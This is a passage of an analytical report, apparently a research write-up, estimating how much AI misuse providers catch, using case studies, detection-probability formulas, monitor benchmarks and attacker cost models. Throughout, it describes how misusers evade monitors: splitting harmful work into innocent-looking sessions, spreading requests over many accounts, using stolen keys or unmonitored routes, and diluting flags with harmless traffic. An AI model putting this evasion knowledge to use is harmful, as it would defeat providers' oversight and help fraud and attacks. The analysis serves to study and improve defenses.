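| Russian state media | False claims about Moldova's president before the election of September 28, 2025 | At least 9 weeks after the election |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Operators registered the fake news site on May 10, 2026 | At most 16 weeks after that date |
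| Political hacker using stolen access | Spring 2026 | The campaign ran for about a month |
| Data thieves using a victim's access | Not given | They used one stolen key for about three weeks |

Anthropic may have known about an operation for part of this time. It says it detected signs of coordination in the French network on September 11, but doesn't say whether it noticed them that day or found them later. A delay can come from slow detection, a long investigation or a decision to keep watching, and the first row doesn't show which. In the Moldovan case, the ban came too late to protect the election.

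Hackers can steal data in much less time than a few weeks. In one of the data thefts, the attackers used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A provider that detected these accounts after two days could still prevent further attacks and warn victims, but it could not undo the theft.

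The political hacker had 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of them. He took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including records of people's political opinions. He worked entirely through API keys (codes that let software use a paid service) stolen from Anthropic's customers, so his requests appeared to come from legitimate companies. In a case like this, banning the account that sent the requests would cut off the customer whose key was stolen, and the hacker could switch to another stolen key.

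Some of the earlier cases also involved long use. In its March 2025 report, Anthropic described a novice who, with Claude's help, developed his malware from a simple script generator into a program with a graphical interface and features for avoiding detection. Anthropic banned him only after he had made this progress. The company has not confirmed that he used the malware against anyone.

The catch rate depends heavily on the unit counted. The account linked to the Emirates used the same instructions, which described an operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, across hundreds of sessions. Anthropic eventually caught the account, so its catch rate for this operation was 100 percent by account, but many sessions had evidently gone ahead by then. The Bangladeshi operator used 29 accounts and a program that requested 15 headlines and three false stories at a time. His known output amounts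 to about 100 such batches.

The distillation campaigns were much larger. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek held over 150,000 exchanges with Claude, Moonshot over 3.4 million and MiniMax over 13 million. Together, the campaigns averaged nearly 700 exchanges per fraudulent account. A single request, such as one for a careful data analysis, could look harmless, and the pattern emerged only when thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts.

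Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which gave Anthropic a chance to limit the copying. But Anthropic does not say when any of the three campaigns began, so their duration is unknown. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Some labs probably kept copying Claude after the publicity in February. In September, Anthropic again accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, among other labs, of copying Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Some of this activity may be what was already publicized in February, because the September report goes back to December 2025. But one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, a newer generation, so it probably took place after February.

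### Why the published cases are not typical

Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has identified. They are useful for learning how attackers work, but a poor basis for estimating how quickly Anthropic catches an ordinary scammer, who may be easier to recognize or may attract less attention.

The larger sample from Guru and colleagues has a similar limitation. Their 832 accounts are a subset of those that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and they chose accounts with enough detail to classify the attackers' techniques. The typical account had used Claude for 16 techniques, such as writing malware or hiding it from security software, which suggests that many of these bans came after extensive misuse. But an account banned after one suspicious request would have left too little detail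 to enter the sample, so the typical hacker may have got less help than these accounts did.

A change in detection can also look like a change in misuse. In this sample, the share of accounts that the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The researchers think attackers were using Claude for more dangerous work, such as operating inside a victim's network, and the recorded techniques support this. But they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

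Some of the most dangerous users may be especially hard to find. One of the accounts belonged to GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a spying campaign it stopped in November 2025. The spies broke into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries, using Claude Code for most of the detailed work. Guru and colleagues gave them the maximum risk score of 100, yet the spies used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Unlike those users, they had Claude carry out a long series of steps with little supervision. Anthropic has since been developing ways to detect this pattern, which suggests its earlier detectors did not cover it well.

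Selection can bias the durations in either direction. A long operation leaves more evidence and gives outsiders more time to notice it, so the known cases may include too many long ones. But the longest-running operations may still be undetected. Calculating a catch rate from the number of cases also requires knowing how many other operations there were, although confirmed misses can set an upper limit on the rate.

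### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

In a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). This revenue came from services Anthropic provided before it limited or ended those customers' access.

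That is a surprisingly large share of revenue, but it does not mean that 5 to 7 percent of users are criminals. The filing does not identify the customers, and a few heavy users can account for a lot of revenue. For example, a company that secretly trains its own model on millions of Claude's answers will pay far more than someone who asks for help with a scam email.

The estimate shows that Anthropic often acts after it has provided a considerable amount of service, but not how much rule-breaking it missed entirely. The figure would be zero if Anthropic had caught nobody, because no customer would have lost access for breaking the rules, and close to zero if it had caught every violator at the first request. A rise could therefore mean that Anthropic was finding more violators or taking longer to stop them.

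Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September 2026 and expects the share to shrink. It also warned that the estimate may change as it finds violations it had missed, and that customers may return through new accounts. If they do, the expansion could raise the number of bans in the second half of 2026 even if the number of people misusing Claude stays the same.

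## How does a small chance of detection add up over many requests?

A provider can miss almost every harmful request and still catch most of the people who send them, because many kinds of misuse take hundreds of requests. This works well only if each request gives the provider a new chance to detect the misuse. False alarms add up in the same way, so many innocent people also come under suspicion.

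### The formula

Suppose each harmful request has a chance q of getting the account banned. The provider misses any one request with probability 1 − q. If the requests are independent, it misses n of them in a row with probability (1 − q)^n, so

chance of catching the account at least once = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Chance per request (q) | Caught within 10 requests | Within 100 | Within 300 | Within 1,000 | Average number answered before the ban |
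|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 9,999 |

The provider needs about 3/q requests to have a 95 percent chance of catching an account at least once. The last column, (1 − q)/q, gives the average number of requests that get through before the first detection, assuming the provider blocks the request it catches. A few accounts that go undetected for a long time raise this average. When q is 1 percent, the provider has caught half of the accounts by request 69.

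The last column also assumes the ban is immediate. If a review takes a day and the attacker's software sends 100 requests an hour, the account can get another 2,400 answers before the ban. Raising q from 1 to 2 percent would prevent about 50 answers, while halving the review time would prevent 1,200.

### Blind spots

A classifier usually misses a request for a reason, such as an unfamiliar language, an effective disguise or a subject with few training examples, and one person's requests tend to have these things in common. If the first request gets through because it is in a language the classifier handles badly, the next 299 will probably get through too. In the extreme case, a program that sends the same text 300 times gives the provider little more than one chance to notice it.

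The table compares three groups of attackers. The average chance per request is 1 percent in each group.

| Chance per request | Caught within 100 requests | Within 300 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 2% for half, none for the other half | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| 9.1% for a tenth, 0.1% for the rest | 19% | 33% | 67% |

In the second group, the provider catches nearly everyone it can detect within 300 requests, and further requests make almost no difference. The provider can detect every attacker in the third group, but it still catches only a third of them within 300 requests. Over repeated requests, unequal chances of detection always let more attackers escape than equal chances with the same average. The escape probability (1 − q)^n rises faster as q falls, so the attackers who are hard to detect gain more than the others lose.

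A provider cannot reliably estimate how many people it will eventually catch from the average catch rate per request alone. It also needs to know how much that rate varies from person to person.

### New accounts and late bans

A ban doesn't stop someone who opens a new account, unless the provider connects the two accounts. Spreading requests over many accounts also weakens bans, because each one stops fewer requests. If q is 1 percent, someone who wants 300 answers gets an average of 94 from a single account, but 284 if he sends ten requests from each of 30 accounts. The provider still has a 95 percent chance of catching him at least once, but it closes only about three of his accounts on average.

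The distillation campaigns described earlier worked this way. Even if Anthropic banned every fraudulent account separately, it made about one ban per 700 exchanges, so q was at most about 0.15 percent. Anthropic had better evidence once it compared accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their timing, and Anthropic also used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognize as a single operation because it used several types of account.

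Linking accounts can also fail when the user is an ordinary individual. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after an automated flag and a human review. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had a system for recognizing repeat violators but found the killer's second account only after her name became public. O'Leary does not say when the killer opened that account or what she used it for.

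The case also shows that catching an account may not be enough. OpenAI had not reported the first account to the police because the company saw no credible and imminent plan. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account under its newer criteria.

Even an effective ban prevents only the harm that would have come after it. If q is 1 percent, someone who needs 20 answers has an 82 percent chance of getting them all, and someone who needs one answer has a 99 percent chance. In the split-up attacks that Pramod and colleagues created, the agent typically went from its first harmful step to the final goal within about ten messages. A monitor with a 1 percent chance of noticing the attack at each message would have only a 10 percent chance of noticing it within ten messages. Repeated chances of detection help most against people who need the model for a long time, such as the operators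 of a fake news network.

### False alarms add up too

The same formula applies to innocent users, with the false-positive rate f in place of q. Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged 0.05 percent of real queries. At that rate, an office worker who sends 100 requests on each of 20 working days in a month would have a 63 percent chance of being flagged at least once.

The flags would fall unevenly, because some people's work resembles misuse. Alfano and colleagues set the threshold of their cyber probe so that it flagged at most 5 percent of a set of difficult harmless sessions. At 5 percent, a security engineer whose work resembled those sessions would have a 64 percent chance of at least one flag in 20 sessions. If the rate for ordinary programming were a tenth as high, a programmer's chance would be 10 percent.

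One remedy is to require several flags before a ban. Suppose that 1,000 accounts misuse a model and a million do not, and that each sends 300 requests. With q at 1 percent and f at 0.05 percent, the results are:

| Flags required | Misusing accounts banned | Innocent accounts banned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 951 | about 139,000 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 802 | about 10,200 | 7% |
| 3 | 578 | about 500 | 54% |

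Requiring three flags prevents more than 99 percent of the wrongful bans, but also about 40 percent of the correct ones. It also delays the correct bans that remain, since the third flag comes after 300 harmful requests on average and the first comes after 100. A provider can require too many flags, as Meta did when it let small advertisers collect eight flags for financial fraud.

A fixed number of flags is also unfair to heavy users. An innocent customer who sends 6,000 requests has a 58 percent chance of collecting three false flags, the same as an attacker who sends 300. A better method is to score the whole account, taking into account how many requests it made. If k of an account's n requests are flagged, then

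odds of misuse = prior odds × (q/f)^k × ((1 − q)/(1 − f))^(n − k).

In this example, each flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 20, and each unflagged request lowers them by about 1 percent. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, three flags in 30 requests give an 86 percent chance of misuse. The chance is 32 percent with three flags in 300 requests and practically zero with three in 6,000.

This formula treats flags as independent, although three flags on nearly identical requests are hardly better evidence than one. It also lets an attacker hide a few harmful requests among thousands of ordinary ones. The resellers in Anthropic's distillation case mixed their traffic with unrelated customer requests, which would have diluted such a score.

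Providers can also give some evidence more weight. OpenAI considers the severity of a violation and any past or repeat violations when it decides on a penalty, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*. Facebook (2020) described a system called SybilEdge that judges new accounts by whom they send friend requests to and how those people respond. A few rejections from users who are good at spotting fakes can be enough to flag an account.

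Human review is the other main remedy. When an account or conversation is flagged at OpenAI, trained staff read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time, and people can appeal the result. In the example above, reviewers would have to check about 140,000 accounts if one flag triggered a review, but only about 11,000 if it took two. Without people in the process, mistakes are hard to correct. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's automated systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that AI often handled the appeals too.

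### What detectors find when they combine evidence

Several studies have measured how much a detector gains by looking beyond a single conversation. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) studied attackers who split a harmful project, such as a phishing kit, into innocent-looking tasks and give the model each one in a separate session. Across nine models, the attackers obtained at least half of what they needed in 37 percent of attempts when they used separate sessions, compared with 19 percent when they asked for everything in one prompt.

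Isak and Dressman then compared detectors on 336 test cases. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6 percent of the attacks, while their system, Magnet, caught 75.0 percent. Magnet keeps a list for each user of the components the model has provided, such as a fake login page or code for sending emails, and raises an alarm when the list covers enough of a known attack. Harmless sessions never remove anything from the list, so an attacker can't use them to dilute it.

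However, an innocent web developer could gradually collect many of the same components. Magnet's scores imply a precision of about 95 percent. If half of the test cases were harmless, it wrongly flagged 3 to 4 percent of the harmless ones, which is far too many for automatic bans. The researchers also tested only two kinds of attack and assumed that each attacker used only one account. The per-user defenses in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) are limited by the same assumption, because they need a stable identity to track.

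A provider can avoid this assumption by comparing requests across all accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group accumulates enough weak signs of misuse, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together. The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns, each spread over many accounts, among harmless conversations.

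| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation separately | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation separately | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The combined monitor also caught campaigns earlier. But the researchers found that its advantage shrinks when harmless traffic is very large, and real misuse is probably much rarer than 1 in 100 conversations. Its false alarms would also add up. At a false alarm rate of 1.47 percent per conversation, an innocent user has a 52 percent chance of being refused at least once in 50 conversations.

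The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people trying to break it reused variants of the same attack under different accounts. But similarity alone is weak evidence because, as *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) points out, harmless users often send similar requests and attackers can reword theirs freely.

The best evidence from actual use comes from Facebook. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes DEC, a system that looks for fake, hijacked, spam and scam accounts. It examines each account along with the friends, groups, devices and internet addresses connected to it. An attacker can control how many friend requests his own account sends, but not how many that account's friends send.

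The researchers tested DEC on accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks. DEC reached 95 percent precision with a catch rate of 50 percent, while a model that used only each account's own behavior did not reach that precision at any threshold. The connections don't explain all of the difference, because DEC also learned from far more examples. With the same information about connections but a simpler training method, its catch rate was 22 percent.

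In regular use, DEC reduced the share of abusive accounts on Facebook from an estimated 5.2 percent to 3.8 percent, so it caught about 27 percent of the abusive accounts that would otherwise have remained. Its precision stayed at 97 percent or higher, and the researchers saw no sign that attackers were adapting to it during a month of measurements. On a random sample of all accounts, including the easy ones that other systems had caught, DEC caught 98 percent of abusive accounts at 95 percent precision.

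AI providers may not be able to match these results, since most chatbot users have no network of friends on the service. But users do have payment details, devices and internet addresses, which can be enough to close a group of accounts together. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a ban on a coordinated network of scammers' accounts that very likely operated from Cambodia. Stopping replacement accounts early also helps. According to Xu and colleagues, Facebook removed 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration.

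Writing style is another possible clue. *User Identity Linkage in Social Media Using Linguistic and Social Interaction Features* (2023) presents a method that uses profiles, language, activity and contacts to find Twitter accounts belonging to the same person. But colleagues may share an internet address, and strangers can write alike, so a provider that closes every account resembling a banned one will lock out some people who did nothing wrong. A weak link is therefore a better reason to review an account than to ban it.

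## What fraction of AI misuse do providers plausibly catch?

AI providers have not published an overall catch rate, so any figure is an inference. The evidence suggests they act against most people who upload known images of child abuse or ask for help with biological and chemical weapons, but perhaps only 5 to 46 percent of those who use a model for scams or influence campaigns. Some of the people they act against come back, so the share they stop is lower.

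### Four steps from misuse to a stopped user

A provider stops someone only if it monitors the traffic, flags the misuse and acts on the flag, and if the action works. This gives

share stopped = monitored × flagged × acted on × effective,

where each factor is a share of the people left from the step before.

Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model. The provider monitors 800 of them, flags half of those (400), acts against 70 percent of the people it flags (280) and stops half of those (140). It therefore stops 14 percent of the people who misuse the model, but its catch rate is 28 percent if a single block or ban counts as a catch. A person counts as flagged if the provider flags any of their requests, and as stopped if they give up misusing that provider's models, even if they carry on elsewhere.

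These numbers are only illustrative. The next table shows how the 14 percent changes when one factor varies and the other three stay the same. The ranges are guesses for misuse in general.

| Factor | Value in the example | Plausible range | Share stopped across that range | Share stopped if the factor were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 80% | 60–95% | 11–17% | 17.5% |
| Flagged | 50% | 10–90% | 3–25% | 28% |
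| Acted on | 70% | 30–95% | 6–19% | 20% |
| Effective | 50% | 20–80% | 6–22% | 28% |

Flagging matters most because it has the widest range. Detectors catch nearly all of some kinds of misuse and very little of others. Making every ban effective would help as much as perfect flagging, while monitoring the remaining fifth of people would add only 3.5 percentage points.

Multiplying averages can mislead, because the four steps tend to fail for the same people. Suppose half of the 1,000 are novices who use the ordinary app, and half are professionals who look for unmonitored routes, disguise their requests and keep spare accounts.

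| | Monitored | Flagged | Acted on | Effective | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 50.4% |
| Professionals | 60% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Average | 80% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 25.6% |

The average factors are the same as in the first example, but the provider stops 25.6 percent of the people instead of 14 percent, and almost all of those it stops are novices. A provider could truthfully report that it stops a quarter of the people who misuse its model while stopping fewer than one professional in a hundred.

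### How much of the traffic do providers monitor?

If checking each request as it arrives counts as monitoring, the share of traffic monitored is close to 100 percent, at least at Anthropic. Its real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, including traffic from customers whose data it does not store. Such checks need not use much compute. When Alfano and colleagues ran their cyber probe on one additional GPU, the main model's output fell by only 0.6 percent.

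Fewer people use models through routes that let someone search their past conversations for patterns. The table shows the main routes to Claude and to OpenAI's models. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many companies' models through Amazon Bedrock. The Bedrock rows are based on AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

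| Route | What the company running the service stores | Who reviews flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's consumer plans | All conversations | Anthropic |
| Direct developer access on standard terms | Requests and responses, for a limited time | The model's provider |
| Direct access with zero data retention | Nothing, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse at OpenAI | Usually only the customer |
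| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 through Bedrock | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| OpenAI's closed models through Bedrock | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| Most other models through Bedrock | Nothing by default | Automated systems |

One exception is that some large customers can use the Fable models on Bedrock without any storage until the end of 2026. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated safety classifiers, and Microsoft warns customers of its Azure OpenAI service that detection "may be less accurate" when no human reviews the flags.

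AWS does not share the stored content with the companies that made the models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some of those companies require Amazon to carry out human review before it can offer their models. Amazon's reviewers may do this well, but when an operation also uses accounts at Anthropic or OpenAI, they see only its activity on Bedrock, which Anthropic's investigators can't see.

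Neither company publishes the share of traffic on each route, but revenue gives a rough idea. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). If misuse were divided the same way as revenue, Anthropic might be unable to search almost half of it for patterns. The share could be smaller, since some of these customers may use Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the stored data itself. It could also be larger, since some of Anthropic's direct customers have zero data retention too.

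But misuse probably isn't distributed the way revenue is. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. A person with a free account brings in no revenue but can still write scam emails. The customers that most want zero data retention include banks, hospitals and law firms, which are unlikely to employ many people who would misuse AI. Counted by person, the monitored share is therefore probably higher than the revenue figures suggest, perhaps 60 to 95 percent. Ban records can't confirm this, because providers mostly ban people whose use they can monitor.

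However, a serious attacker can choose how to get access to a model. If someone steals an API key from a company with zero data retention, that company's privacy settings also apply to the thief's use of the key. Anthropic says it is hard to detect the theft of business customers' credentials without monitoring their traffic, and gives this as one reason for storing data from its newest models.

Even a provider that stores everything may not be able to tell users apart. An app built on Claude can serve thousands of people through a single developer account, and Anthropic lets developers choose whether to pass on an ID for each user. Without IDs, one person who sends 300 harmful requests looks the same as 300 people who send one each. Anthropic would have to either ask the developer to find whoever is responsible or cut off the whole app.

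### What happens after a flag

Blocking an answer with a classifier is automatic, but bans usually take longer. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an early description of the company's enforcement, mentions that staff prioritize and queue cases for human review. Some flags therefore wait, and a provider that sets its flagging thresholds low will have more flags than its staff can read.

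The newer privacy arrangements for business customers could make providers less likely to act. OpenAI's staff would have to decide on a penalty without reading the conversation, although customers can share more if they appeal. Anthropic plans to send the flags to the customer, which should work well against a rogue employee or a stolen key. If the customer were a front company, though, the warning would go to the people running the operation.

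A provider can also act too weakly, as OpenAI did when it banned the Tumbler Ridge killer's first account without telling the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" about that, according to the German broadcaster DW. The first three steps had worked in this case, but the ban did not keep her off ChatGPT.

How often bans fail is the least studied of the four factors. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much bans slow people down. Testers try to get harmful answers from a protected model. Whenever the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds a penalty to the time they have spent, but leaves the account open. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the provider's identity checks. A ban barely matters if a new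 account takes ten minutes to get, but many people will give up if it takes two weeks and a forged passport. The method doesn't measure the share of people who stop, but a provider could estimate that share from the delay if it knew how long attackers were willing to keep trying.

### Do the platform figures carry over?

There are good reasons to expect AI providers to catch a larger share of misuse than Facebook's automated systems caught of hate speech. Facebook estimated internally that it automatically removed 3 to 5 percent of hate speech, counted by views.

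A social media company usually sees only a finished post and has to guess what its author meant. An AI provider sees the request, the answer and often the planning that led up to them. People who want useful help have to explain what they want, and the answer can reveal that a request was dangerous. The provider can also refuse before any harm occurs, and it can set a lower threshold for refusals than for bans. Facebook's estimate also covered only automatic removals and dates from 2021, when classifiers were much worse at interpreting language.

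In other ways, the platform and spam figures overstate what AI providers are likely to catch. Email providers and banks learn from victims' reports, but AI providers rarely can. Someone who receives a fraudulent email doesn't know which model wrote it, so they complain to the email provider or the bank. Outsiders can also report a hateful post to Facebook, but they can't read private conversations with Claude. Outside tips did lead Anthropic to two influence operations, but the sources of those tips had noticed the operators' activity elsewhere.

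The intent is often hidden too. A hateful post usually contains the offense, while a scam email may read like an ordinary message from a supplier and be fraudulent because of who sends it. Seeing the whole conversation helps a provider less when it contains only a small part of the scheme. The user can write the fake invoice with one model, build the website with another and never mention the victim to either.

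Each argument is right about a different kind of misuse. An AI provider is better placed than a social media company or a bank to catch misuse when the answer itself is dangerous, as with detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. It is worse placed when the harm depends on what the user later does with an ordinary-looking text. So the platform figures probably understate how often providers catch weapons requests and overstate how often they catch careful scammers.

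### Ranges for five kinds of misuse

The table applies the four factors to five kinds of misuse, and all of its numbers are inferences. "Acted against" is the product of the first three factors, and "Stopped" is the product of all four. Each result's low end multiplies all the low values, and its high end multiplies all the high ones, so the typical person probably falls between them. A skilled attacker may lower every factor and land near the low end or below it.

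| Kind of misuse | Monitored | Flagged | Acted on | Effective | Acted against | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known child-abuse images | 90–99% | 85–99% | 95–99% | 60–90% | 73–97% | 44–87% |
| Closely guarded biological and chemical requests | 85–99% | 75–98% | 95–99% | 40–90% | 61–96% | 24–86% |
| Cyberattacks | 65–90% | 30–80% | 50–85% | 20–60% | 10–61% | 2–37% |
| Scams and influence campaigns | 80–95% | 15–60% | 40–80% | 20–50% | 5–46% | 1–23% |
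| Harmful work split into harmless-looking steps | 50–85% | 5–40% | 30–70% | 20–50% | 1–24% | under 1–12% |

**Known child-abuse images** are the type of misuse most like bulk spam. The same files circulate repeatedly, and a provider can identify a violation from a single upload, without context or a victim's complaint. Monitoring is also unusually broad. OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention, and AWS checks images on Bedrock automatically. The "acted on" factor is so high because US law requires AI providers to report such material. The low end allows for altered files and for services that don't check against every database. The range excludes newly made images and conversations about how to groom a child.

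**Biological and chemical requests**, like money laundering, rarely produce a victim who could report them. But the guarded subjects are narrow, so a classifier can use a low threshold without disturbing many people, and it can block a request before the model answers. A non-expert is also likely to need many answers, which gives the provider repeated chances to notice. However, a jailbreak that works once may work again, and a person who needs only a few answers gives the provider little time. The value for "effective" is low for these reasons and because a person whose question is blocked can rephrase it.

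**Cyberattacks** fall in the middle. Attackers reuse malware and tools, and an agent that breaks into a network leaves a long record of commands. But a security engineer testing her employer's systems leaves a similar record, so a provider has to review many flags before it can ban anyone. In tests, the best detectors caught from under 60 to over 90 percent of attacks, mostly with more false alarms than a provider could accept as grounds for a ban. Long sessions give the provider many chances to detect an attack, which raises the high end of the estimate. Stolen keys reduce both the share of activity that providers monitor and the effect of a ban. A ban may also come too late to prevent a theft that takes only hours.

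**Scams and influence campaigns** resemble spam when the operator works in bulk and money laundering when the operator works slowly. Anthropic had plenty of repetition to find in the Bangladeshi operator's identical batches of fake stories, but there is almost none when a romance scammer asks a model to make a few messages sound warmer. Classifiers for weapons or hacking don't help much here either. The two share a row because the model's task is so similar, but influence campaigns probably belong in the upper half of the range, since they need a steady supply of text and investigators at several companies look for them.

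**Harmful work split into harmless-looking steps** most resembles money laundering, because nobody complains and no single request shows the intent, so only routes with some stored history count as monitored here. Magnet caught 75 percent of such attacks in tests, but under easier conditions than a provider faces. A provider has to keep false alarms low enough for real traffic and deal with attackers who use several accounts, so catching 40 percent would be a good result.

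### What researchers, providers and critics think

Published judgments mostly concern where detection fails, and none of those below gives an overall percentage to compare with these ranges. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compares several specialized detectors on single text prompts, but the researchers had no access to the in-house systems of companies such as Anthropic and noted that no public evaluation of those systems existed. AI companies have published more since then, including Anthropic's results for its weapons classifiers, but nothing that covers all misuse.

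Pramod and colleagues think benchmark results probably overestimate real safety, because nobody can list every harmful goal in advance and a real adversary can be more inventive than a test. This supports keeping the "flagged" values well below the test scores, as the table does in all but the first two rows. AI Lab Watch was similarly skeptical of OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT Agent. Clymer and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that a developer could show that misuse risk is low without catching everyone, by measuring how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards. But their example is hypothetical and concerns novices with less than $30,000, not professional hackers or governments.

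Providers concede the most about misuse spread over many requests. Anthropic calls it "not sufficient" to analyze each interaction separately and then discard the data. It had a reason to stress this weakness, because it was defending a data storage rule that many of its business customers found difficult. OpenAI had the opposite incentive when it announced that it would keep offering zero data retention, but it still said that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. It also cited people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. This agreement between two competitors with different interests is fairly good evidence that the last row of the table should have the lowest rate.

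### Which range would change most with one new fact?

The range for biological and chemical requests would change the most in percentage points. The evidence that providers flag and block these requests is fairly strong, but they don't publish how many blocked people eventually get an answer from the same company's models. If 90 percent of blocked people gave up or failed, the share stopped would be 55 to 86 percent. If only 40 percent did, it would be 24 to 38 percent. Anthropic or OpenAI could study this by following a sample of blocked accounts, plus any later accounts they can link to the same people, and having experts read the model's later answers.

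The last row is the least certain in relative terms. The share of split-up projects that providers flag could plausibly be 5 percent or 40 percent, and the estimate would be eight times higher at 40 percent than at 5 percent. Even at 40 percent, though, providers would stop at most about one in eight of the people who split up their projects.

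## Does catching only a part of misuse change attackers' costs and profits?

Partial enforcement can ruin a business that earns a cent or two per request, even if most requests get through. It matters much less to someone who needs a few valuable answers. The best measurements come from spam and other online crime, where enforcement raised attackers' costs, but often for only a few weeks. Attackers can also switch to another model, which limits how much any one provider can raise their costs.

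### What a ban adds to the cost of a request

Suppose an attacker pays c for each account, every harmful request has a chance q of getting the account banned, and the attacker replaces each banned account. He then loses an average of q accounts per request, so

added cost per request = c × q.

| Cost of a new account (c) | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.005 cents | 0.05 cents | 0.5 cents |
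| $5 | 0.5 cents | 5 cents | 50 cents |
| $200 | 20 cents | $2 | $20 |

Expensive accounts and good detection can substitute for each other. If an account costs $200 to replace, catching 1 percent of harmful requests adds an average of $2 to the attacker's cost per request. If an account costs $5, the provider has to catch 40 percent to add the same amount.

Besides the subscription fee, an attacker may need a new phone number or payment card for each account, and setting it up takes time. He loses little from a ban, though, if the account was nearly used up. If each account allows only 100 requests, he has to keep buying new ones anyway, and a ban after the 90th request loses him only ten requests.

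Bans stop a profit-seeking attacker only if they cost more per request than he earns from it. The table shows three invented attackers.

| Attacker | Requests | Profit without bans | Profit if bans add 5 cents per request | Profit if bans add $2 per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of fake reviews | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | −$40,000 | −$1,990,000 |
| Scammer | 10,000 | $5,000 | $4,500 | −$15,000 |
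| Data thief | 500 | $50,000 | $49,975 | $49,000 |

The review seller earns a cent per request, so even the cheap accounts make his business unprofitable. The data thief earns $100 per request, so they barely reduce his profit. If each request carried a 1 percent chance of a ban, accounts would have to cost $10,000 each to cancel out his earnings. At the same ban rate, someone who wants 20 answers about a poison, and isn't trying to make money, would lose an average of $40 in accounts, even if each one cost $200.

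The review seller can also adapt by asking for more reviews in each request. If he asks for 50 at a time, he needs only 20,000 requests and earns 50 cents from each, so a cost of 5 cents per request reduces his profit by a tenth. However, larger batches may be easier to detect.

Better detection is better for honest users than more expensive accounts. If a provider wrongly bans an account after 1 in 10,000 harmless requests, an honest user loses an average of 0.05 cents per request when accounts cost $5 and 2 cents when they cost $200. Raising the price of an account increases the cost per request in the same proportion for honest users and attackers, while better detection increases it only for attackers.

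### Certainty and severity of punishment

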